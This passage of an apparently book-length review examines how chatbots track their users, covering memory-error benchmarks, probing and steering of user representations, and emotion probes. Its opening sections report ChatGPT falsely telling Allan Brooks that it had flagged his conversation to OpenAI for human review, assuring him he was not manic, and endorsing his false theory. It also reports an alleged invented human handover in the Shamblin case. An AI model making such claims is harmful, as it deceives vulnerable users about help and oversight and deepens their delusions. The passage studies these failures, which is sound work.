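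In these messages, ChatGPT also made false statements about Brooks himself. On May 13 it told him that he had cracked 1024-bit encryption keys, which he had not done. On May 19 Brooks wrote that his brother thought he was experiencing some sort of mania. ChatGPT acknowledged that he had barely been sleeping and was talking about a "Theory of Everything", then assured him that he was neither manic nor delusional. The model had relevant information in its context and used it to explain away the brother's concern.

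Brooks began to doubt the theory after another chatbot, Google's Gemini, put the theory's chances of being true close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT, which eventually said that it had reinforced a false narrative. On May 24 it wrote that he had spent three weeks skipping meals, going to sleep with the theory in his head and contacting national security agencies. This matches the complaint's account of those weeks. But ChatGPT also wrote that the world "didn't even know" what he was going through, although he had mentioned his brother's worry five days earlier.

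Brooks then tried to use ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the whole conversation of more than a million words, and *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints long extracts from his analysis. When Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to hear about this immediately, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT said that his language of distress automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he asked for the status of the report a few hours later, ChatGPT said that it had submitted multiple critical flags and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

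None of this was true. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew how its systems worked, but he found ChatGPT so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that OpenAI confirmed it had not. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, points out that ChatGPT also has no access to the system that flags conversations. It could neither send a report nor see whether one existed.

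The claim about the automatic flag could have been true, because companies do run classifiers on conversations. But a New York Times investigation, also excerpted in *Chatbot Psychosis*, found that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Even if some classifier had flagged the conversation, ChatGPT's statement would have been true only by luck.

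The grounded statements differ from the invented ones in what they depended on. The message of May 24 would probably not have mentioned a security agency if Brooks had never contacted one. But ChatGPT would have written the same things about the flags whether or not OpenAI had received any.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team and described the psychological harm. According to Adler, the team first explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. When he protested, it sent him general advice about hallucination. OpenAI received a report of his crisis only because Brooks sent one himself. A user who believes the chatbot has already alerted someone has less reason to send one.

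Adler mentions another distressed user, who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died in April 2025. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

### Zane Shamblin and the announced handover

Zane Shamblin died by suicide at 23, and his parents sued OpenAI in a California court on November 6, 2025. According to a summary of the case by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they say he was a successful student who started using ChatGPT for homework, and that it later encouraged him to withdraw from other people. The family also alleges that a message in the chat announced that a human was taking over, when no such handover existed.

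The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model Shamblin used, to track past conversations and mirror users' emotions. If what he wrote triggered the message, some part of the system was responding to real signs of danger, though the handover would still have been made up.

How to classify such a message depends on its source. If the language model wrote it, it was a confabulation, and a fairly predictable one, since customer service agents often say that a colleague will take over. If the product displayed a fixed notice, the language model did not hallucinate, and the fault was in the software around it. A user may be unable to tell which happened, but the company should be able to tell from its logs.

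In case A, the user writes that she is desperate and cannot cope. Suppose the chatbot replies, "I can hear how desperate you are, and I've asked a counsellor to join us." The first half of the reply is grounded and true. The second half also depends on her message, because the chatbot wouldn't have mentioned a counsellor if she had written about her holiday. But the second half claims that a counsellor has been contacted, so it would be grounded only if it depended on whether the product had contacted one.

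A developer can test whether a chatbot's announcements of a handover to a human are grounded. Suppose the chatbot has a function that alerts a human and returns either a confirmation or an error. If the chatbot announces a handover whichever result it gets, or without calling the function, the announcement is ungrounded. If a product has no such function, any announcement of a handover is false.

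### How often saved memory is wrong

These cases show that chatbots make such errors, but not how often. Researchers have measured the error rate for saved memory by inventing users whose lives they know completely. For *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) created 20 such users, each with a career, relationships, a state of health and changing tastes. They used AI to generate long conversations between these users and an assistant, totaling about 30,000 exchanges, along with a list of nearly 15,000 details that a memory system should store.

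They separately tested each stage of six memory systems that developers can attach to a chatbot. In the extraction stage, the system selects what to store. In one of their examples, a user writes that she has become fascinated by parrots and is reconsidering her old dislike of them, but the system records that she dislikes parrots. In the updating stage, the system has to replace old notes. If a user's health improves and then worsens, for example, it should replace the note that the user's health is good. Finally, a language model uses the notes to answer questions about the user.

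The researchers also planted false details about the user, which the assistant mentions as if it remembered them and the user neither confirms nor denies. A good system should ignore these details, because storing them would turn the chatbot's own inventions into records about the user.

These are the results for four of the systems on the shorter version of the test:

| | Mem0 | Memobase | MemOS | Supermemory |
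|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details stored that should have been | 43% | 15% | 74% | 42% |
| Accuracy of everything stored | 61% | 32% | 60% | 61% |
| Planted false details ignored | 57% | 81% | 45% | 52% |
| Updates made correctly | 26% | 5% | 62% | 16% |
| Questions answered correctly | 53% | 35% | 67% | 54% |
| Questions answered with false content | 19% | 30% | 15% | 22% |

MemOS stored the most correct details and gave the most correct answers, but it also accepted more than half of the planted falsehoods. Memobase ignored most of them, largely because it stored so little. When the researchers added a lot of irrelevant conversation in a longer version, MemOS ignored only 29 percent of the planted details. Mem0 ignored 88 percent but stored just 3 percent of what it should have.

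Most failed updates were omissions. If a system never stored that a user was in good health, it has no old note to correct when her health declines. All six systems made wrong updates less than 2 percent of the time, but Chen and colleagues warn that this rate makes the systems look better than they are, because few details reached the updating stage.

The test has some limits. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, both answered the questions and graded the systems, though human annotators checked more than half of the shorter conversations and rated about 96 percent of the material correct. The users were artificial, and the researchers did not test the memory features built into ChatGPT or Claude.

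More recently, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How*. They followed 20 simulated users through 25 sessions each, in which an AI agent did tasks that depended on what it had learned about the user earlier. On tasks that involved operating applications, the agent succeeded in 84 percent of sessions when it had the correct memories, but in only 22 percent when it used the built-in memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent could usually do the tasks, so the main problem was its information about the user.

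As the history grew, the share of failures that involved links between memories also rose, from 60 percent in early sessions to 73 percent in late ones across the methods tested. For example, a system can store every fact correctly but still fail to connect a user's new diet with how she likes her groceries ordered.

### Agreeing to memories that do not exist

Sometimes the user supplies the false memory, for example by asking what the chatbot thought of the painting class she told it about, when she never mentioned one. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 questions that contained plausible but false memories. They were part of a set of 1,700 questions about the misuse of personal information, based on long conversations involving 20 people. Another language model graded the replies from 0 (complete agreement with the false memory) to 100 (complete resistance).

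| | No memory system | With a memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 22–27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 14–17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37 | 17–27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 19–26 |

The right-hand column gives the range over four memory systems. Every system made every model in the table worse at rejecting false memories, even though the memories it stored were real. Three of the four models also did badly without any memory system, so the tendency to agree does not come only from the stored memories. These are small or older models, and the strongest current ones may do better.

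Hu and colleagues looked for the cause in the way the systems retrieve notes. A memory system usually can't put everything it has stored into the context, so it selects the notes that seem most relevant. It converts the user's message and each note into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. If q is the embedding of the message and m that of a note, a common measure of similarity is

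similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

where q · m is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and |q| and |m| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The system ranks the notes by this score and passes the top ones to the language model. In the question-answering part of HaluMem, it passed on 20.

This procedure has no natural way to represent the absence of a record. Some notes always rank highest, even if none answers the question. If the user asks about a painting class, the system may return a note about a pottery class and another about her favourite painter. No note records that she never mentioned a painting class, because that is a fact about the whole store of notes, and the model receives only a selection from it. Hu and colleagues found that the systems retrieved many notes even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. The models then gave the notes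 more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

A minimum similarity score would remove many of the unrelated notes but would not solve the problem. The researchers also wrote questions that only appeared to concern the user's known interests, and the notes that one system, MemU, retrieved for these questions had an average similarity of about 80 percent. Similar texts are on the same subject, but one doesn't necessarily support the other.

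Even a system that could report an empty search would have to be careful about what it concluded. Suppose that it is equally likely that a user did or did not mention a class, and that the system stores 43 percent of what it should, as Mem0 did in HaluMem. If it never invents a note about a class, the chance that she mentioned one although no note exists is

(0.5 × 0.57) / (0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.36

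So a chatbot with such a memory can truthfully say "I have no record of that", but "you never told me that" would often be false.

Hu and colleagues tried two remedies. One reranks the retrieved notes and filters out those that seem unhelpful, and the other compresses the notes. Both only partly solved the problem, and often made the chatbot worse at using personal information when it was needed. None of the combinations performed nearly as well as the same models without memory.

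Qin and colleagues instead trained a model to manage the notes. During training, they compared its notes with a correct set to show it what was missing and where each piece of information belonged. With this manager, the agent succeeded in 41 percent of all sessions, compared with 21 percent with Claude Code's built-in memory.

### When a user's history distorts other answers

Accurate information about a user can also lead a chatbot to make errors about other things. If a user has often credited a film to the wrong director, a chatbot that remembers this may repeat the name when she asks who directed it. The record of what she wrote is correct, but the model treats it as evidence about the film.

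Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, count an error as caused by personalisation if the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. To study such errors, they built PFQABench, a set of 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half require the user's history, and the other half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone.

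They also simulated the effect on learning by having small language models play users and question larger models about facts the small models did not know. The simulated users answered 10.5 percent less accurately on average when the larger model had access to a personal history. This result is suggestive at best about people, who can notice an odd-looking answer and check it elsewhere.

The researchers then tried to correct the errors inside the model. If h(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer for question x, and h(x, u) for the activations when the model also has the user's history u, then the effect of the history is

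v = h(x, u) − h(x)

They trained a probe to estimate from the activations how likely the history was to distort a factual answer. In the simplest version, the system subtracts v when this estimate passes a threshold, which restores the activations the model would have had without the history. A gentler version shifts the activations by an amount that depends on the estimate, so the model can still use the history when it helps.

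Across three models, the method and its variants raised the average of the personal and factual scores by more than 50 percent. The method works on the model's activations, so only someone with access to them can use it. It also addresses only the history's influence on factual questions. If a user asks about herself and the saved note is false, the model needs an accurate note, and subtracting the history would leave it with no information about her.

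## Whether models form an internal representation of the user

Suppose a user writes that she has an exam tomorrow and that her mother has taken away her phone, and the chatbot answers as if she were a teenager. The network may contain a representation of her age that shapes the reply. Or the words "exam" and "mother" may make certain phrases more likely without any representation of age. Both processes can produce the same reply, so researchers have to look at the network's activations to tell them apart.

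### What it takes to represent something

In machine learning, "representation" often means no more than an activation, and in that sense every model represents everything it processes. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapted their conditions to language models. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property, such as a user's age, if three things hold:

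- The activations carry information about the property.
- The model uses that information to perform its task.
- The activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

The condition about use is needed because, as Millière and Buckner point out, a network may ignore information that a probe can find.

The misrepresentation condition matters because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model is given the sentence "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell, but when "she" is changed to "he", it answers that the doctor was. Perhaps the model represents the doctor as male, but that explanation makes sense only if a representation can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same conditions to a small network that compares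 faces. A variable inside the network normally tracks whether two faces show the same expression. If it takes the value for "same" when the expressions differ, that helps to explain the network's wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation too closely to a particular task, which makes it hard to generalize about a model. It also argues that misrepresentation need not be a condition of representation. But both parts of Harding's account are useful for claims about users. A model might use a user's age when recommending a film but not when correcting her code. Anyone who complains that a chatbot took a child for an adult assumes that it could get the child's age wrong.

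### How probes and steering work

To train a linear probe for age, researchers go through these steps:

1. They collect conversations and label each one, for example "child" or "adult".
2. They run each conversation through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer and one token. In a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this gives a list of 5,120 numbers.
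3. They give the probe one weight for each number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability.
4. They adjust the weights on most of the conversations, typically 80 percent, until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.
5. They test the probe on the remaining conversations.

If h is the list of activations and w the list of weights, the probability is

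p(child) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h))

A linear probe is kept simple so that it can't compute much itself. If it succeeds, the information must already be in the activations in an accessible form. The probe's weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations lie along it.

Harding counts the information condition as met if a successful probe exists. The reason comes from information theory. The information that activations carry about a property Z is

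I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is what remains once one has the activations. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the users are children, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

To test for use, Harding proposes removing the information from the activations without otherwise changing them, then checking whether the model's output gets worse. This is difficult in practice because the same activations carry information about many properties, and nobody knows exactly how the later layers use them. The test for misrepresentation is to correct the information in a case where the model goes wrong and check whether the output improves.

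Most studies of users rely on steering, which adds to the activations instead of removing something:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a direction, such as the one for "child", and α is the strength of the push. If the replies then become more suitable for a child, the direction affects the output. But a large α can create activations that never occur in ordinary conversation, so the effect doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction.

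### Four traits in a Llama chatbot

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) published the founding study of user models in chatbots, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They looked for internal representations of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model from Meta.

The researchers found no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model generate 13,900 conversations. A typical instruction asked for a conversation between an assistant and a male user that reflected his gender. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 infer the traits from the text. Its answers matched the assigned labels in 88 percent of cases for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. It could not infer education unless the user stated it.

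The researchers trained two kinds of probe. For a "reading" probe, they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. For a "control" probe, they recorded the activations at the last token of the user's own message, just before the model answers. On conversations held back for testing, the reading probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the trait, and the control probes were right 91 to 96 percent of the time.

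For each trait, they then wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards one group and then towards a contrasting one, and asked GPT-4 to match the two replies to the groups. Guessing would have been right half the time. GPT-4 was right on 93 to 100 percent of the questions when the researchers steered with the control probes, and on 80 to 93 percent with the reading probes. In one of the stranger results, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after steering towards low socioeconomic status it said no direct flights were available.

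Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings during a chat, and 19 people tried it. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. A program that called everyone a college-educated adult woman would have done better, averaging at least 82 percent, because all the participants had degrees, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

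Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but matched the model's replies. In one, a man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. One would expect this if the model used a mistaken representation of the user, but the same wording could also have misled the probe and the model separately.

### Word counts do as well as the probes

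Garg (2026) makes the strongest criticism of these accuracies in *How High Is 0.6?*. Like Kazei in his study of confabulation, Garg compares the probes with a classifier that sees only the text. He calls the classifier's score the "floor".

Garg trained a classifier on the conversations Chen and colleagues had released, using counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters, with rarer ones weighted more heavily.

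| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common group | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Word counts, whole conversation | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| Word counts, user's messages only | 98% | 91% | 98% | 95% |
| Word counts, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's | 88% | 76% | not available | 90% |

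Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the word counts, and every control probe scores slightly below the word counts. The classifier did about as well from the user's messages alone, so the clues are in what the invented users write. The last row suggests that the classifier partly learned the style of the AI that wrote the conversations, which has nothing to do with the trait.

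Garg calls the distance between the floor and a perfect score the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

For gender this is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. Because the denominator is so small, a difference of one or two points changes the result a great deal, so he relies on the direct comparison.

The criticism also weakens an argument that Chen and colleagues made for their probes. Accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones, and they took this to suggest that the probes were not just picking up the raw text. Since word counts do equally well without using any layers, the rise may only mean that the later layers make the same clues easier for a linear probe to use.

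Garg's method doesn't undermine every probe. He also applied it to a published study of whether models represent the truth of a statement. A classifier trained on word counts from statements comparing numbers did no better than guessing on translations from Spanish, with 49 percent right, while probes of the model's activations reached 97 percent. The probes closed 94 percent of the gap between the word-count result and a perfect score, so the activations contained information that the wording alone did not supply.

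The invented users in Garg's study were supposed to reveal their traits, so high accuracy on their conversations cannot show whether the model has a user model. He writes that testing this would need data in which the wording does not cue the trait.

A text model receives only text, so its activations can't carry more information about the user than the text does. If nothing in the wording pointed to a user's age, no probe could find it. The useful data are texts that reveal a trait to a reader with general knowledge, but where a classifier that only counts words couldn't learn from the probe's training examples which words indicate that trait.

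In one test, Chen and colleagues gave the model five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. The reading probe, trained only on invented conversations, got 85 percent right, averaged over women and men, and the control probe got 70 percent. Garg did not run his word counter on these comments. Its accuracy for gender fell to 76 percent just from moving from one AI's conversations to another's, so it might well do worse than the reading probe on Reddit, but confirming that would require running the comparison.

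### How far steering answers the criticism

Although word counts can predict a label, they don't explain why the replies change when researchers change the activations. Garg presents his method as a complement to such interventions, and his criticism doesn't undermine the steering results. In Chen and colleagues' design, GPT-4 would have been right only about half the time if the intervention had been a meaningless disturbance, so such a disturbance can't explain success rates near 100 percent.

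That explanation need not involve the user. A push towards "wealthy" might make the model more likely to talk about luxury whatever the topic, and GPT-4 would still match the replies correctly. The probe classes a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, but in slides for a talk, Fernanda Viégas (2024), a co-author of the study, asks whether it has captured an attribute of the user or only of the words. One way to find out would be to test the probe on "I wash my boss's Rolls-Royce", which mentions the car without suggesting that the user is wealthy.

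The false claim about flights to Hawaii is harder to explain by vocabulary, because the push changed what the model presented as fact. But conversations about cheap travel may mention connecting flights more often, and the push could have worked through that association.

Another difficulty is that steering one trait can change others. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two copies of the same model. One copy processes a conversation. The other receives only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as which option best describes her intent. A trained method compresses the first copy's activations into 128 numbers and adds them to the second copy, so that it gives the answers the model would give with the conversation in view. Any information about the user from the conversation must therefore pass through those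 128 numbers.

Holmov and colleagues then steered the model by changing the numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed the model's answer about the user to the intended one 78 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for steering the ordinary activations and 13 percent for a random push of the same size. However, steering one trait also changed 37 percent of the answers about the other twelve. Chen and colleagues had assumed that a model represents each trait independently, and they listed this assumption as a limitation of their study.

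The 78 percent figure is also limited as evidence of how the model normally works, because the training searched for changes to the activations that would alter the model's answers about the user. The result shows that researchers can control those answers effectively, but not that the model uses the same mechanism on its own. The test has one advantage over the dashboard study, which is that its questions are explicitly about the user and don't depend on the tone or topic of a reply.

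### Names, jobs and sports

A probe's success is harder to explain by word counts when it is trained on one kind of clue and tested on another. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race and class. Each prompt also mentioned someone with different traits, such as the rich neighbour of a user who says she is poor, so the probes had to learn to tell the user's traits from the other person's. Another 500 prompts contained no explicit statements of these traits.

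The researchers used four open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes scored above 0.98 in the three larger models and above 0.92 in the smallest.

They then applied the same probes to prompts in which the user gave only a name or an occupation. In Magistral, a French model, the AUC was 0.989 for the gender that US census records associate with a first name and 0.984 for the race they associate with a surname. Across 50 occupations, the gender reading rose with the share of workers who are women. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models, where 1 would mean that both measures put the occupations in the same order. Readings of class followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations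 from 0.40 to 0.70.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results show that the models associate a name such as "Connor" with the same direction in their activations as an outright statement of gender. This is better evidence of an internal representation of the user than accuracy on conversations written to display a trait. They don't report how well a classifier using only word counts would do, but it probably wouldn't score high, because training on statements such as "I'm a man" gives it no information about what "Connor" suggests.

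The direction may still represent the name rather than the user. In the training text of OLMo, one of the four models, the share of women among people mentioned in an occupation correlated at 0.80 with the model's gender reading for that occupation. The activations could reflect an association between "nanny" and "female" that would appear whoever the nanny was. The probes did distinguish users from third parties when the traits of both were stated. The equivalent test for names would compare "I'm Connor" with "my brother is Connor".

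The associations also affected advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put a user's sport into the system prompt, as if from saved memory, and asked which of two jobs would suit the user. GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job 83 percent of the time when the sport was associated with men, and 63 percent when it was associated with women. When users instead stated their gender and asked what they should do "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98 percent of the time. The researchers could observe only GPT-5's behavior, not its activations, so the link to an internal user model is an inference from the open models.

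### When a stereotype contradicts what the user said

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had already pointed out another flaw in the dashboard study's data. The AI that wrote the conversations mostly conveyed a trait through stereotypes, so one can't tell whether a probe detects the trait or the stereotype.

To separate the two, the researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates and tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In some conversations, the user began by stating a trait. In all of them, the user asked six questions about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, which were either neutral or stereotypically associated with some group. The researchers trained their probes only on the opening statements and gave the probes an extra category, "no information".

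When users did not state their identity, the probe classed them as Asian in 7.4 percent of conversations with Gemma 2 9B about neutral topics and in 98.8 percent of those about topics stereotypically associated with Asian people. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent.

The results were more telling when the stereotype contradicted the user's own statement, for example when a user said he was a man and then talked about designing clothes. In Llama, the probe then gave the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. In Gemma, the stereotype often outweighed the statement. For users who had said they were white or non-binary, and for those with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 percent of conversations and the stated one in 24 to 39 percent.

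Gemma's replies changed as well. When the researchers asked for things like a story or a book recommendation to fit the user's background, the wrong gender appeared in 8 to 26 percent more of the answers than after neutral topics.

These are clear cases of misrepresentation, because the text contains the right answer and the activations point to the wrong one. They also cast doubt on how much the activations represent the user. Someone who hears a man introduce himself doesn't start to think he is a woman when he mentions sewing, but the networks seem to treat a stated identity as one clue among many, which later words can outweigh. Llama did better in neutral conversations, where nothing contradicted the stated trait, and its probes still gave that trait more than 90 percent of the time at the end.

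Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct much of the problem by steering the models' activations towards the identity the user had stated. That identity then became the most probable completion of "I think the gender of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, in more than 77 percent of the conversations. But when the user had stated no identity and they steered towards "no information", the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Steering towards "no information" therefore did not make the models neutral, even though the probe could detect that category.

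A user would see little of this by asking. When users asked directly about their own race, gender or another trait, the stereotyped group appeared in at most 2 percent of answers for any model or group. In the dashboard study, Llama declined to guess the user's gender in 88 percent of conversations, and in one example the middle layers already favoured the correct word before the last two layers replaced it with a refusal. So when a chatbot says it cannot tell a user's gender, its activations may still carry that information. (A later section takes up what a model's statements about itself are worth.)

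### Real conversations and refusals

Most of these studies use invented users who describe themselves in short, tidy statements. Holmov and colleagues tested whether the results hold for about 27,000 real chatbot conversations, combined with 31,000 adversarial prompts. They covered 13 user attributes, including gender, education, politics, trust in AI and how sophisticated the user's reasoning seemed.

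Probes trained on explicit or stereotyped cues scored 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1 on new examples of the same kind, using a measure that weights rare and common categories equally. They scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural material. Probes trained on the natural material scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that material and transferred better, scoring 0.58 to 0.72 on the explicit cues.

This seems to conflict with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, whose probes transferred from explicit statements to names with hardly any loss. But a sentence such as "My name's Connor" is still a short introduction, and an AUC for two categories is easier to keep high than a score for six emotional states or five political orientations. The labels also differ. Holmov and colleagues wanted to find out what the model infers about the user, so they labeled the natural material with the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions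 about the user. They did not check whether those answers were true. The scores on this material therefore measure how well the probes agree with the model's answers, not whether the model is right about the user.

They also estimated that only about 20 percent of a summary is specific to the user. The rest is largely the same across users and amounts to a default user, whom the probes classify as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. The probes assigned high confidence only to "benign". A correct reading for a user who resembles this default is therefore weak evidence that the model has picked up anything about that user.

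The same kind of representation seems to influence whether a model refuses a request. In Llama 3.1 8B, the representation of a user's intent predicted whether the model would refuse. When Holmov and colleagues changed this representation without changing the request, the model refused less often, though it still refused most of the time. Changing the representation of the user's gender had no more effect than a random change to the model's internal state.

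It is less certain that the direction represents the user's intent. People who make harmful requests are more likely to have harmful aims, so the same activations could represent how dangerous the request is. The directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and hostility were also nearly the same, which suggests that they represent something broader than any one of these labels. By contrast, *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, divides user personas into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each occupies a small region with several dimensions rather than one general direction for the user. Positions within these regions predicted whether the model refused individual prompts, and steering along them changed the model's profile of the user.

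### This user, or the kind of person who writes such text

A language model has no user during pretraining, but a document's style and content often show what kind of person wrote it, which helps the model predict the next word. Researchers therefore use the activations of ordinary language models to estimate traits of people who have never used a chatbot. Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* that most work on such tasks takes this approach. They see a need for "human language models" that model the author and provide a state for the person as a whole.

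A chatbot could apply the same ability to its user's messages. Its activations would then represent the kind of person who tends to write such text, and its reply would suit that kind of person. In cases B and C, a desperate user and a novelist type the same words, so the activations may accurately represent the typical writer of those words but still be wrong about the novelist.

The occupation results show the same gap with ordinary traits. Suppose nine in ten nurses are women, and a model's activations lean towards "female" to that degree when a user mentions being a nurse. The activations match the statistics but lean the wrong way for every male nurse. To represent a particular male nurse, they have to change when he mentions his wife's pregnancy or says he is a man, and stay changed when he starts talking about clothes.

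By this standard the evidence is mixed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes distinguished a poor user from her rich neighbour, and their readings hardly weakened over five further turns, so the models kept track of who had which stated trait. Gemma's failure to retain a stated identity is evidence against this. On balance, the activations of these models carry information about traits of the person writing, and changing that information changes the replies. It is much less clear that the models hold a stable record of an individual rather than a running estimate based on the latest clues. All the activations come from open models with at most 24 billion parameters, and the strongest chatbots may track individuals better.

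Better data could settle much of this. Researchers could compare "I'm a nurse and my brother is a banker" with "I'm a banker and my brother is a nurse". Both sentences contain the same words, so word counts can't distinguish them, but a probe that detects the user's traits should. Researchers could also recruit real users, verify their traits, and report how well word counts alone predict those traits from the same conversations. To test whether the model uses information about a trait, they would have to remove that information, as Harding proposed, and then check whether the model's advice fits its users less well than after a random removal.

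## How well models recognise a user's distress and beliefs

A user's age stays the same throughout a conversation, but her mood can change from one message to the next, and so can her beliefs. Studies of how well language models follow such changes often run together three abilities:

- Classifying: the model gives the right label when someone hands it a text and asks, for example, whether the writer is at risk of suicide.
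- Registering: the model's activations carry the information during an ordinary conversation, when nobody has asked for a label.
- Responding: the information changes the reply in a suitable way.

A model might label the message in case B a warning sign if a researcher asked about it, but simply write the letter the user wants.

### Emotion in the activations

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, compared how often seven small open models named the emotion in a text correctly with how often probes trained on the models' activations identified it. They assembled about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments, each labelled with one of six emotions or as neutral. Random guessing would have been right 14 percent of the time. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right 51 percent of the time, and its probe 72 percent. For a model of the same family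 with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 79 and 81 percent.

The smallest model's activations seem to contain information about emotion that its answers leave out, and the larger model can state nearly all of it. Part of the gap between the probes' results and the models' answers may instead arise because the probes learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any.

A weakness of the study is that a larger Qwen model wrote the labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model, which is not always the same as being right about the writer. For example, the message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" has the label "sadness". Zhang and Zhong also don't compare their probes with a classifier that counts words, a comparison that seriously weakened the case for probes of age and gender.

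Two of the models often replied to the messages in a different tone from the user's. Qwen3-4B answered only 18 percent of angry messages angrily. A calm reply is often the best one, so the model may still have recognised the anger. A probe could detect the user's emotion hundreds of tokens into the reply, with anger and fear lasting longest and joy fading quickly. But a long, soothing reply is a clue that the user was upset, so the probe may have picked up the emotion from the reply.

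### Separating the user's emotion from the assistant's

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, and recorded its activations on those stories. The direction for an emotion is

v(emotion) = average activation on its stories − average activation across all emotions

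They also removed patterns that vary in emotionally neutral text.

These directions respond to situations as well as to emotional words. When a user wrote that he had been unemployed for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice, the "desperate" direction became active, though he never used the word.

Another of their tests comes close to case B, where the danger is unstated. A user writes that she has just taken some Tylenol, feels great and wants help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers, with the greatest difference at the last token before the reply. The two messages differ by only one digit, so emotional vocabulary can't explain the change. The user may well feel great, as she says, so Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the activity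 as an assessment of the situation rather than a representation of her mood.

A sad message often gets a sad reply, so it can be hard to tell whether such activity concerns the user or the reply the model is about to give. The researchers wrote eight messages for which the user's emotions and the tone of the reply should differ. In one, a user has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing. The emotions active at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those active just before the reply (0.11). The emotions active just before the reply predicted its tone well (correlation 0.87).

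The "loving" direction became more active just before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed. This resembles the stock sympathy in case D.

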